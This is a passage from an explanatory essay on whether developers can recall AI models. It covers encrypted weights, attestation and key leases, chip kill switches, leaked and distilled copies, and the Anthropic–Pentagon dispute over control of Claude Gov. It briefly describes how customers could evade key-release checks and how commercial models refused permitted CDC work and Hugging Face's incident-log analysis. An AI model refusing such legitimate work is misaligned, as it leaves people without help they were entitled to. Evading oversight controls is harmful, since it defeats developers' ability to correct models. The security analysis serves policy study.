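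Each tensor $W_i$ gets its own random key $k_i$, and a master key $K$ encrypts all of these keys:

$$c_i = E_{k_i}(W_i), \qquad w_i = E_K(k_i)$$

The file contains the encrypted tensors $c_i$ and the encrypted keys $w_i$, so only $K$ has to stay secret. Encrypting a model with 32 billion weights in 707 tensors made the file just 178 kilobytes larger.

The header also contains the address of the server that holds $K$ and a policy, which is a set of conditions for using the model. The developer signs the header, so any change to the conditions invalidates the signature. A customer's computer then loads the model in five steps:

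1. The loading program checks the developer's signature.
2. It tests the local part of the policy, for example whether the computer has an approved identifier.
3. It sends the header and its measurements of the computer to a key broker, a key server that also judges whether the conditions hold.
4. The broker checks the signature again, compares the measurements with the remote part of the policy, and returns $K$ if they match.
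5. The program decrypts each tensor when the software first needs it, and keeps the readable version in memory.

Encryption slows loading. In one common program, the 32-billion-weight model took 108 seconds to load instead of 21, and in another 112 seconds instead of 8. Most of the extra time went on copying data rather than decrypting it. Once loaded, the model ran at nearly its usual speed.

The X-pire! server stored the expiry dates, so Anna could change one whenever she liked. CryptoTensors stores the conditions in the signed file, and the developer can't change them in copies that customers already have. A policy could include an expiry date, but to revoke access before then, the developer would have to make the broker withhold $K$ even from customers who meet the file's conditions. Zhu and colleagues assume that a trustworthy broker exists and leave integrating it to later work, so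 their experiments measure the overhead of encryption and don't test revocation.

### The customer who already has the key

Zhu and colleagues define the attacker as someone who has the complete file but none of the keys. This describes a thief who copies the file from a public website, but not a customer who has paid for the model, passed the broker's checks and received $K$.

That customer is in the same position as Ben. The loading program is ordinary software on the customer's computer, so the customer can save the master key or the decrypted tensors and never contact the broker again. The local part of the policy doesn't prevent this, because whoever controls the program can delete the check. The remote part is harder to avoid, but a modified program could send the broker false measurements.

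A leaked master key also affects everyone, since it opens every copy of the file. The developer could re-encrypt the 707 small keys with a new master key, which takes very little work. But anyone who had saved the old file and master key could still open that file.

### A key that the customer never sees

A trusted execution environment is meant to close this gap by keeping the key from the customer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that decrypts the weights only inside the environment's protected memory.

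The customer's machine must pass remote attestation before it receives the key. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps for servers with its chips. The developer prepares the encrypted model, the software that will run it and the conditions for releasing the key. When the customer starts this software, a verification service sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The main processor and the AI chip return signed evidence of their hardware, settings and software, all tied to that nonce. The service compares this evidence with a list of approved values. If everything matches, the key broker sends the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.

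The nonce prevents a customer from recording the evidence of a legitimate start and reusing it later. The check on the software is just as important, because the hardware isolates a program but does not make it trustworthy. If the program had a command for exporting the weights, the customer could use it. The developer therefore approves one exact version of the program.

That version can also include a lease timer and code that erases the weights when the lease ends. If the customer removes the timer, the software's fingerprint changes and the broker won't release the key. A machine can therefore enforce a lease against its owner, if the hardware works as intended and the owner can't tamper with the clock.

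Large models also need protection on the AI chip, which does most of the calculation. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) examined one such chip, Nvidia's H100, in *Confidential LLM Inference*. The H100 encrypts data travelling between it and the main processor, but not its own memory or the direct links between several such chips. The researchers report that its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

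### When a phone next needs the key

Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues built a version for phones in *Offline Model Guard* (2020). They wanted speech recognition to keep recordings on the phone without letting the user copy the vendor's model. Like X-pire 2.0, their system relies on TrustZone, but it runs the model in an enclave, a protected compartment separate from both the phone's operating system and TrustZone's secure world.

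The enclave sends the vendor signed evidence of its code, along with a public key $PK$. From $PK$ and a nonce $n$, the vendor derives a key for this enclave and this version of the model:

$$K_U = f(PK, n)$$

The vendor encrypts the model with $K_U$ and sends the encrypted file to the phone, which keeps it in ordinary storage. The enclave needs $K_U$ from the vendor each time it starts and loads the model. Bayerl and colleagues point out that the vendor can stop sending the key, for example when a licence has expired, and the enclave then can't decrypt the file.

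The nonce also prevents users from going back to an old version. Suppose version 1 of a medical model recommends wrong doses and version 2 corrects them. A user who prefers version 1 could save the encrypted file and later copy it back onto the phone. But the vendor used a new nonce for version 2, so the new key doesn't open the old file, and the vendor no longer sends the old key. Releasing an update can therefore also recall the previous version.

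Because $K_U$ works for only one enclave, the vendor can also cut off a single phone. The vendor has to encrypt a separate copy of the model for each phone, which is easy for the 49-kilobyte model that Bayerl and colleagues tested. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a developer would do better to encrypt the weights once, as CryptoTensors does, and encrypt the small master key separately for each machine.

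Refusing the key does not stop a model that is already running. Between questions, the phone's operating system gets back the enclave's processor core, but the decrypted model stays in locked memory, so the user can ask more questions without contacting the vendor. Bayerl and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the phone works without a signal. But the phone requests the key again only when it reloads the model, so a vendor that wanted a faster recall would have to add a lease.

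*Separating Intelligence from Inference* makes a similar choice. It lists as a benefit that vendor outages do not affect models running on customers' machines.

### Permission for every answer

By contrast, the OML proposal requires the owner's permission for every input. Cheng and colleagues describe several ways to enforce this, one of which uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The enclave checks the user's permission token before it decrypts the weights and runs the model, and encrypts the weights again before it finishes. Without a valid token, the user gets either noise or a refusal.

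This would make a local model almost as easy to recall as a hosted one, because a refusal would take effect at the next question. The owner would need to see only the short code computed from the question, not the question. But the machine would need a connection for every answer, and decrypting a large model each time would be slow. Zhu and colleagues decrypted a tensor of about 300 megabytes in 0.055 seconds. At that speed, decrypting the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take four to five minutes. A practical version would have to keep the weights decrypted in protected memory and check only the token each time.

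Protected AI chips are now commercially available. Chrapek and colleagues rented a protected H100 from Microsoft's cloud for their tests. Cheng and colleagues had thought that this approach couldn't yet work for models with billions of weights, because such chips were not available when they wrote.

Another OML design needs no trusted hardware. The customer's machine calculates on encrypted weights and inputs and produces an encrypted answer, which only the owner can decrypt. The customer never has readable weights, so the owner can end all use by refusing to decrypt the answers. Cheng and colleagues estimate that working on encrypted data often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and eleven and a half days.

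The version that they actually built, OML 1.0, detects unauthorised use only after it has happened. The developer trains the model to give particular replies to secret test questions. Companies that host the model agree to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services. If a reply matches and the host has no permission on record for that question, the host loses its deposit. Suppose a host fails to report a fraction $\alpha$ of its queries. The chance that $n$ independent test questions will expose it is

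$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

If a host failed to report one query in ten, 50 test questions would catch it about 99.5% of the time. After a recall, a developer could use the same questions to find public services that still offer the model. Hosts can weaken the method by training the model further, but in the experiments at least half of the test questions still worked after ordinary retraining, as long as the model held no more than about 2,000 of them. A customer who runs the model privately doesn't have to answer an inspector's questions.

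### What protected hardware costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much trusted execution environments slow down language models. They ran three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on Intel server processors. In most tests on a single processor, the protection reduced the number of words produced per second by less than 10% and made each word take up to 20% longer to arrive. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, lost 4% to 8% of its speed. To make up for that loss, a company with many such machines would need roughly one extra server for every 12 to 24 it already had.

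These figures are encouraging for small models but may not apply to the largest ones. Spreading a model over two Intel processors increased the slowdown to between 12% and 24% with one type of protection and to as much as 230% with another. Using several H100s together also causes delays, because the direct links between them are unprotected and data has to take a slower route through the main processor. Between separate protected servers, data moved at 3 gigabytes per second instead of 40. A model like Kimi K3 needs at least eight chips, so these delays could matter more than the slowdown from protecting each chip. The B100's encrypted links should help, but Chrapek and colleagues couldn't rent one in protected mode and expected the extra encryption to cause some slowdown too.

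Google's on-premises product, which spreads Gemini over eight H200 chips, shows that a company can at least sell a protected system of that size.

### Frontier models on customers' premises

Several companies began offering such systems in 2025 and 2026. The companies advertise them mainly for keeping customers' data private and developers' weights secret, rather than for recalling models. How useful they would be in a recall depends on where the key is kept and how often the machine has to request it.

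Google's offer has the clearest limit, because the connected version can lose contact for only 30 minutes, which works much like a lease. A customer who expected a recall and pulled out the network cable would gain half an hour at most, if the hardware protections weren't broken. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August 2025 that the platform could run Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, with protection on both the main processors and the AI chips. Dell adds that the models and data stay encrypted from system memory to the AI chip's memory. A later description from Dell mentions newer Gemini models and clusters of several servers.

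The security company Fortanix announced a platform with Nvidia in October 2025. According to Fortanix (2025), it runs on the customer's premises and releases keys from a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing them) only to an environment that has passed its attestation checks. Fortanix also quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, which makes speech models, on the benefits for government, healthcare and finance. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two more developers that protect their weights on customers' premises: Deepgram, which also makes speech models and works with Fortanix, and SpaceXAI, which works with Dell. These descriptions explain what a machine must prove to get a key, but for a recall, a developer would also need to know how soon the machine has to prove it again.

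Nvidia has published a general design for developers of frontier models and promises that the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights", even in a customer's data centre. But the developer places the keys in a key management service on the customer's premises. Such a server can go on releasing keys while its connection to the developer is down, which protects the customer from outages but also means the developer can't revoke a key by switching off a server of its own. The developer has to get an order through to the customer's server, and the customer may be able to block that order.

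The design gives the developer some control. According to Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, the developer controls the retirement of old keys when it replaces a model or a key. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to fail closed if the evidence or the policy doesn't match. Both rules can prevent a model's next start. But the published sequence for releasing a key ends when the model begins to answer requests. To stop a running model, the developer would also need the approved software to check regularly for permission.

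The privacy that attracts customers also makes it harder for the developer to notice when a recall is necessary. Under Nvidia's design, the developer does not see the questions or answers, and the logs include key releases but not prompts. Without the kind of record Anthropic had for Fable 5, the developer would have to rely on the customer to report misuse, even if the customer was responsible for it.

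### Trust in the chip and its maker

Attestation requires the developer to trust the companies that make the hardware instead of the customer. A processor signs its evidence with a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate. The developer can't look inside the customer's processor to check this. If the manufacturer's design has a flaw, or if somebody steals its signing keys, a machine could pass the check and still let its owner read the weights.

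Mistakes in the approved software can have the same effect. Chrapek and colleagues compared two kinds of protection from Intel, one for a single program and one for a whole virtual machine. Protecting the whole virtual machine was much easier with large AI systems, but the developer also has to trust the operating system inside it, which gives an attacker more code to search for errors.

The customer also has the machine in its own building and can tamper with it for as long as it likes. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that exposed secrets in the protected environments of current server hardware. Bayerl and colleagues had explicitly assumed that the attacker couldn't attack the hardware. That assumption suits an ordinary phone user, but not a company or government that is determined to keep a recalled model and can hire specialists.

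When a weakness becomes public, the developer can set its verification service to reject the affected processors. Nvidia's verifier already rejects outdated firmware and revoked certificates. Rejecting the processors keeps new keys from vulnerable machines, but it also cuts off honest customers, such as a hospital using a diagnostic model, until they can update or replace them.

Trusted hardware still protects a model much better than CryptoTensors on an ordinary computer, where a customer can save the key with only modest programming skills. Breaking into a protected server takes expertise and time, and most business customers have little reason to try. But a developer whose model could help build a weapon should choose its on-premises customers as if each might one day extract the weights.

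### Phones and home computers

Apps on ordinary phones usually have weaker protection. Apple, for example, lets app makers encrypt the models in their apps. The phone fetches the key when the app first loads the model, then stores the key so that later use doesn't need a connection. This protects the file in the app store but gives the developer little chance to revoke the key afterwards. In 2021 Zhichuang Sun and colleagues studied apps with on-device models and found that 41% did not protect the models at all. The researchers could extract the models from 66% of the apps that did.

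A further problem is that the graphics chips people buy for home computers lack a protected mode. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an H100, which has one, at about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for a high-end consumer chip. Running a whole model inside the main processor's protected area instead can make it up to 50 times slower. Researchers have therefore tried to protect only the most sensitive weights and run the rest on the unprotected graphics chip.

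Li and colleagues tested five kinds of this partial protection against an attacker who also had a similar public model. The attacker's copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made by someone who could only ask the model questions. With no protection, the figure was 4.57, so some of the methods achieved almost nothing. The private training had changed weights throughout the model, so the unprotected part revealed much of that training. For CryptoTensors, Zhu and colleagues suggest saving time by encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts of a model, but an attacker may likewise be able to rebuild those parts from the rest.

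Li and colleagues developed an alternative in which the developer starts with a public model, leaves its weights unchanged, and trains small private additions that run inside the protected area. In their tests, this was as secure as protecting the whole model and required about a tenth as much computation. The developer could recall the additions by withholding their key, which would remove whatever the private training had added. The public model would keep working, so the recall helps only if the danger comes from the additions.

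### Licences and off-switches in AI chips

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, suggested that AI chips could require a licence and stop working if nobody renewed it. The licence would resemble a lease on a key, but it would control the chip instead of the model. If a company ran a dangerous model and a payroll system on the same chips, switching off the chips would stop both. If the company had readable weights, it could also move the model to chips that don't require a licence.

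A chip licence has the advantage of not depending on how the developer delivered the model. If a customer has already extracted the weights, withholding a key is useless, but disabling the customer's chips would at least take away the means to run the weights. To recall a model this way, someone would have to know which chips were running it, and the customer would have to be unable to get others.

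Licences for parts of a chip already exist. In 2023 Intel began selling server processors with some features that stay off until the customer pays for them. A remote switch that disables a whole AI chip is much more contentious. In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote that its products had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, focused on verifying where exported chips were.

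If a verifier using Nvidia's attestation system rejects a chip's evidence, the chip can't get the key to an encrypted model. It can still run any model whose weights are readable, so the system is not an off-switch of this kind.

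## Copies that need no key

A key server has no control over a copy of a model that runs without a key. Most such copies are made deliberately. Some customers insist on a model that its developer cannot switch off, and some developers release their weights to everyone. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US military showed that a customer may greatly fear an off-switch even when none exists.

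### Claude inside military networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, which it got through Anthropic's business partners. One partner, the defence technology company Palantir, hosted Claude inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

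The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after handing it over. Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask. A safeguard in Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a complete new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they let it replace the old one.

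The argument for recall fails here because its first premise, that the model needs something the developer controls, is false. The customer has the weights, the software and the hardware. Encrypting the weights would not give the developer control if the customer also ran the key server.

Anthropic's contract forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical means of enforcing either rule. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products,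 and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

### The fear of an operational veto

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto" and that it might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

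Two episodes added to this fear. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two rules. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Before the Pentagon applied the label, Anthropic's chief executive had told it that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

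Anthropic responded to this fear with a sworn statement from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him writing that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working". The company also denied having a back door or a remote kill switch.

The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael had called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. On March 24, four days after Ramasamy's statement, he wrote only about the risk that Anthropic might tamper with new versions before delivery. Government lawyers later told the California court that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a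 hearing in Washington in May, the government's lawyer still spoke of "an operational veto", but also of restrictions hidden in the software "that the government isn't aware of".

The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27 the California court set aside the label that Hegseth had based on a law against sabotage by adversaries. It held that the law covers covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms has done neither. It also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a second label, which was based on a broader law from 2018.

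The D.C. Circuit's majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). They also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive acts, and thought it did not cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

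On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning concerns the next version of the model, which Anthropic could withhold, as in lazy revocation. It does not depend on Anthropic being able to stop a running copy. A developer has influence over a customer that always wants the newest model, because that customer has to keep dealing with it, but refusing to supply a new model does not stop copies that are already running.

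A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals work without a key or a connection. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. But the developer has to choose such refusals before delivery, so they cannot help with a danger discovered afterwards, which is when a recall is needed.

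### Why a buyer would want a model that nobody can revoke

An army that depends on a key server can lose its model in several ways. The developer may revoke the key because it objects to an operation. An enemy may cut the connection, or break into the server and revoke the key. A model on a network deliberately isolated from the outside cannot renew its lease, so if it fails closed, it would stop when the first lease ran out. Any of these could happen during a battle, when a replacement is hardest to arrange.

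Another argument is about who should decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that sided with the Pentagon, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic said it did not want such a veto. In its public statement, it promised that if the Pentagon chose another supplier, its models would stay available on the terms it had proposed "for as long as required". Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a buyer who dislikes a model can choose not to buy it.

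If Anthropic had put a lease into Claude Gov, the Pentagon's original complaint would have been correct. The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to "deny" its function, and held that the person needs no bad motive. A key server is designed to deny function, so on that reading a developer that installed one purely for safety might still qualify as a supply chain risk, although the court did not consider such a system. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June can only have made customers want their own copies more.

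The only recall in the Pentagon dispute came from the customer. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another. The surrounding work was slower, because a replacement has to pass security reviews and people have to learn its particular mistakes.

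A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a customer-controlled model can ask the customer to switch it off, and the customer can do so quickly. That should be enough for most faults, because an army does not want a model that misreads intelligence reports, and a hospital does not want one that misses tumours. A request is likely to fail when the customer wants the behaviour that worries the developer. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a request to stop using a model for either would probably have achieved nothing.

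### Weights that came down too late

The developer of an open-weight model usually does not know whom to ask. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the open-weight language model WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it, and 404 Media reported that they had re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

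In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the code repository for VibeVoice, a model that turns text into lifelike speech, after it found people using the model in ways it had not intended. The activity list on Hugging Face's *backups* shows that a user maintained a copy of a version with 7 billion weights there. That account stores copies of other developers' models, including one with 685 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so volunteers can keep copies of even very large models.

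Website owners have had the same experience. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media had shown that people used the site to make pornography of others without their consent, and payment companies had pressured Civitai. The site gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face.

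The same thing happened in a smaller case in 2026. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the official pages of an image model with 4 billion weights began to return errors. Versions that other people had converted to different file formats stayed online, and users advised one another to save the official code in case it was removed too.

Civitai's warning gave people time to copy the models. WizardLM-2 came down without warning, but the few hours it was available were enough for people to copy it. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 can be downloaded in that time. A developer would have to notice its mistake almost immediately to withdraw a model before anyone copied it. WizardLM-2's developer noticed that quickly, but people still copied the model.

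None of these models could help anyone build a weapon, and nobody with real power tried to suppress the copies. A government determined to find every copy of a dangerous model would get further than Microsoft did, but it would still start with an unknown number of files on unknown disks, some in countries that would not help.

### Why a key cannot come later

Suppose Microsoft had put WizardLM-2 back online in encrypted form, with the key on a server. New users would have needed the key, but people who already had the readable file would have had no reason to switch, since their version did the same things without one. They could also have shared their copies, and new users choosing between the two versions would have chosen the unencrypted one.

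If Anna had first uploaded her plain photograph to Facebook, encrypting it a day later would have protected her only from people who had not yet seen it. In terms of the four premises, anyone who holds readable weights already has something that lets the model run, and the developer cannot take it away later.

The common programs for running models could do the check instead, by carrying a list of hashes of recalled models and refusing to load any file that matched, much as Firefox carries a list of revoked certificates. This would catch a careless user with an unaltered file, but a user could get around it by keeping an older version of the program or by changing a single bit of the file, which would give it a new hash. The converted copies of Mage-Flow would have passed the check without anyone trying to evade it, because conversion rewrites the whole file.

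### Fine-tuned, distilled and leaked copies

People also often fine-tune a published model, training it further on their own examples. The result is a new file with a new name that can still do most of what the original could. If the original turns out to be dangerous, its fine-tuned versions probably are too, and the developer has no list of them. Whether anyone can recall a fine-tuned model depends on where its weights are. OpenAI can withdraw a version that a customer fine-tuned on its servers by no longer running it, but a version built on downloaded weights runs without any help from the original's developer.

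Training a new model on another model's saved answers, known as distillation, produces a copy without access to the original's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

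These are far fewer answers than Cheng and colleagues' formula gives for reproducing a model with trillions of weights. But the copiers already had capable models and, according to Anthropic, wanted particular skills, such as programming and using software tools. Limits on each user are also a weak defence, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which an enthusiastic programmer could easily reach.

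The premise that users keep nothing fails here because the copier has its own model, which would keep working if Claude were switched off. Distillation can also happen quickly. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fable 5 was available for a little over three days before it was withdrawn in June.

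Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and a count of questions does not measure how much the other models gained from the answers. If they gained a lot, that is a serious problem for recall, because Moonshot publishes its weights. Anthropic could have withdrawn its own hosted model in an evening, but a skill copied from that model could remain in published weights that nobody can withdraw.

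Leaked weights are the simplest case, because the copy is exact. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the web forum 4chan. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, and the head of the French developer Mistral then confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. In both cases the weights leaked through people the developer had given access to, without a break-in at a data centre. The Mistral file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to show where a copy came from. A watermark may deter future leakers, but it doesn't stop a leaked copy from working.

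The Pentagon's copy of Claude is beyond Anthropic's control, but it stays inside guarded networks, so Anthropic at least knows who has it. If someone leaked the weights, the copy would become like any other open-weight model, except that Anthropic would have had no chance to test it for open release.

### What a developer can still do

A developer can replace the model on devices it manages, as makers of driverless cars already do. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 of its robotaxis because their software might let them drive past a school bus that had stopped for children. The recall followed the same legal procedure as one for faulty brakes, but the remedy was new software, so no owner had to bring in a car. Waymo had finished installing the update by November 17, before the public heard of the recall.

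This went smoothly because Waymo runs the fleet itself and wanted the fix. A phone gets an update only when it is next online, and an owner who prefers the old model can decline it. Anthropic could not push an update to models in the Pentagon's networks. Updates therefore reach nearly every copy on devices that the developer operates, most copies on devices whose owners don't object to the update, and no copies held by someone determined to keep the model.

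Hosting sites can take a model down, and this matters even when copies survive elsewhere. Hugging Face has more than two million models and is where most people look first. A model removed from there is harder to find, and a newcomer can't easily tell whether a copy from an obscure site is genuine. X-pire! has a similar effect on a party photograph, because few people will bother to hunt for a copy.

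The effect of a takedown depends on how consistently the site applies it. In *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but still hosted models that imitated President Joe Biden's. One of the site's founders had personally removed a model, saying that political uses broke the terms of some underlying software. A site that treats such similar models differently, even when it knows about both kinds, will probably also miss many renamed and converted copies of a recalled model. To do better, sites would have to compare what models do as well as their names and hashes, and agree to act on the same day.

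A developer can write to the users it knows about. It knows its business customers from their contracts, and some developers ask people for their names and email addresses before they download weights. A notice helps a hospital that would want to stop using a faulty model if it knew about the fault. The notice can't reach people who got the weights from someone else.

Whether the developer can demand deletion in its notice depends on the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 requires users to delete the model if Meta ends the licence because they broke its terms. The widely used Apache licence grants its rights irrevocably, so a developer that has chosen it can only ask users to delete the model. Even with a deletion clause, the developer has to trust users to comply, because it can't inspect their disks.

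Governments can go further and forbid a model's use. Such bans work well on companies, since a bank or a cloud provider has auditors, staff who may report it and a great deal to lose. They work much less well on private individuals, and they often apply to the service instead of the model. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, which affected its chatbot, but anyone in Italy who had downloaded the weights could still run them at home. Governments can also make it a crime to possess a model, as the British government announced in February 2025 that it planned to do for AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Such a law deters people who might otherwise have kept a copy out of curiosity. It also lets police act when they find a copy, though they still need some other way to find it.

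All of these measures work best against people who would not have misused the model. Only the decision to publish affects everyone, so a developer has to do much of the work of a recall before release, including the testing that came too late to matter for WizardLM-2.

A developer can also use a hosted period before releasing a model's weights as a trial. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for a time before it published the weights. A longer gap, with a public commitment to withhold the weights if serious problems came up, would give outsiders time to look for dangers while a recall was still possible. However, users of a hosted model see it only with its safeguards in place, and anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove those safeguards. The developer therefore also has to strip the safety training from a copy and test that copy.

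### The case for publishing weights anyway

Many people who favour open weights see it as an advantage that publication is irreversible. Hugging Face (2026) argues that governments and public institutions can adapt open-weight models to their own data under their own laws, and that running them on domestic hardware makes a country less dependent on cloud services under foreign control. In June 2026 a single order from Washington ended access to Fable 5 for users in every country. Nobody could have done the same to a model whose weights were already on local servers. A European ministry might want that protection against the American government, and the Pentagon wanted much the same protection against Anthropic.

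Refusals by commercial models are another reason to use open-weight ones. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an attacker using an autonomous AI agent had got into some of its internal data and stolen several credentials. When it asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs, their safeguards blocked the requests, presumably because records of an attack resemble plans for one. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company used an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead. The problem was real, though Hugging Face's business depends on shared models, which gave it a strong reason to publicise the story.

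OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* replies that "openness cuts both ways". Users can remove an open model's safety constraints and use it for purposes its developer never intended. The attacker could have run the same Z.ai model as the defenders, with as little interference. Whether the defence benefits when both sides have the model depends on the task. A company that can use an open model to read its logs faster gains something even if its attackers have one too. The defence gets no similar benefit from a model that explains how to make a pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than copying instructions.

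Governments can get much of what Hugging Face wants for them without anyone publishing weights. A developer can deliver weights under contract to a ministry, as Anthropic delivered Claude to the Pentagon, and the ministry then has a model that no foreign order can switch off. The developer can no longer recall that copy but knows where it is. The developer also decides who gets such a contract. For a small company, a university laboratory or anyone else too poor or too little known to get one, a public download may be the only way to have a model of their own.

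A stronger argument for publication is that even if a recall were possible, it would achieve little when several open-weight models have about the same abilities, because a criminal could switch to another. Publishing one more such model therefore adds little risk, and it matters little that the release can't be undone. This argument does not cover the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability, because until its release, developers can still switch off every model at that level. The same reasoning weakens any defence of a later release that points to the first, because somebody had to decide on the first release without that excuse.

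OpenMined mentions reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to China's most capable AI systems. Such limits could prevent people abroad from getting the next Kimi model, but the copies of K3.1 Pro they have already downloaded would keep working.

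## Who may order a recall, and who bears the cost

A key server can stop a useful model as quickly as a dangerous one. Perlman worried mainly about accidents. Her storage system can delete any single file on demand, but she calls this option "dangerous" and knows of no compelling use for it.

The danger is that this option can destroy files nobody meant to delete. The storage system keeps one table with a key for every file. To delete a file, it removes that file's key, encrypts a backup of the new table under a fresh key, and has the server destroy the key to the old backup within, say, three days. Suppose a fault corrupts the keys of some seldom-opened files and nobody notices for weeks. By then the server has destroyed the key to the last good backup, and the files can't be recovered. Perlman saw a similar weakness in commercial key managers that synchronise with one another, because a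 single machine can make all the others delete a key.

She preferred a custom key for a whole class of files, like the one for the captured ship. Deleting such a key takes "a very conscious and auditable action" at each server, and a company can require several administrators to agree to it. She also used several independent servers, so that one server's mistake would not lose the data. This also helps if somebody tries to force a server to misuse its power.

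### Two servers out of three

Suppose an encrypted local model depends on a key $S$, and the developer wants any two of three servers to be able to unlock it. Perlman's design relies on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The developer picks a random number $a$ and computes three shares, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$:

$$s_1 = S + a, \qquad s_2 = S + 2a, \qquad s_3 = S + 3a \pmod p$$

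Any two shares are enough to compute $S$. For example, $2s_1 - s_2 = S$. A single share reveals nothing about $S$, because $a$ could be any number. The developer encrypts each share for a different server, so the customer's machine needs help from two servers to run the model.

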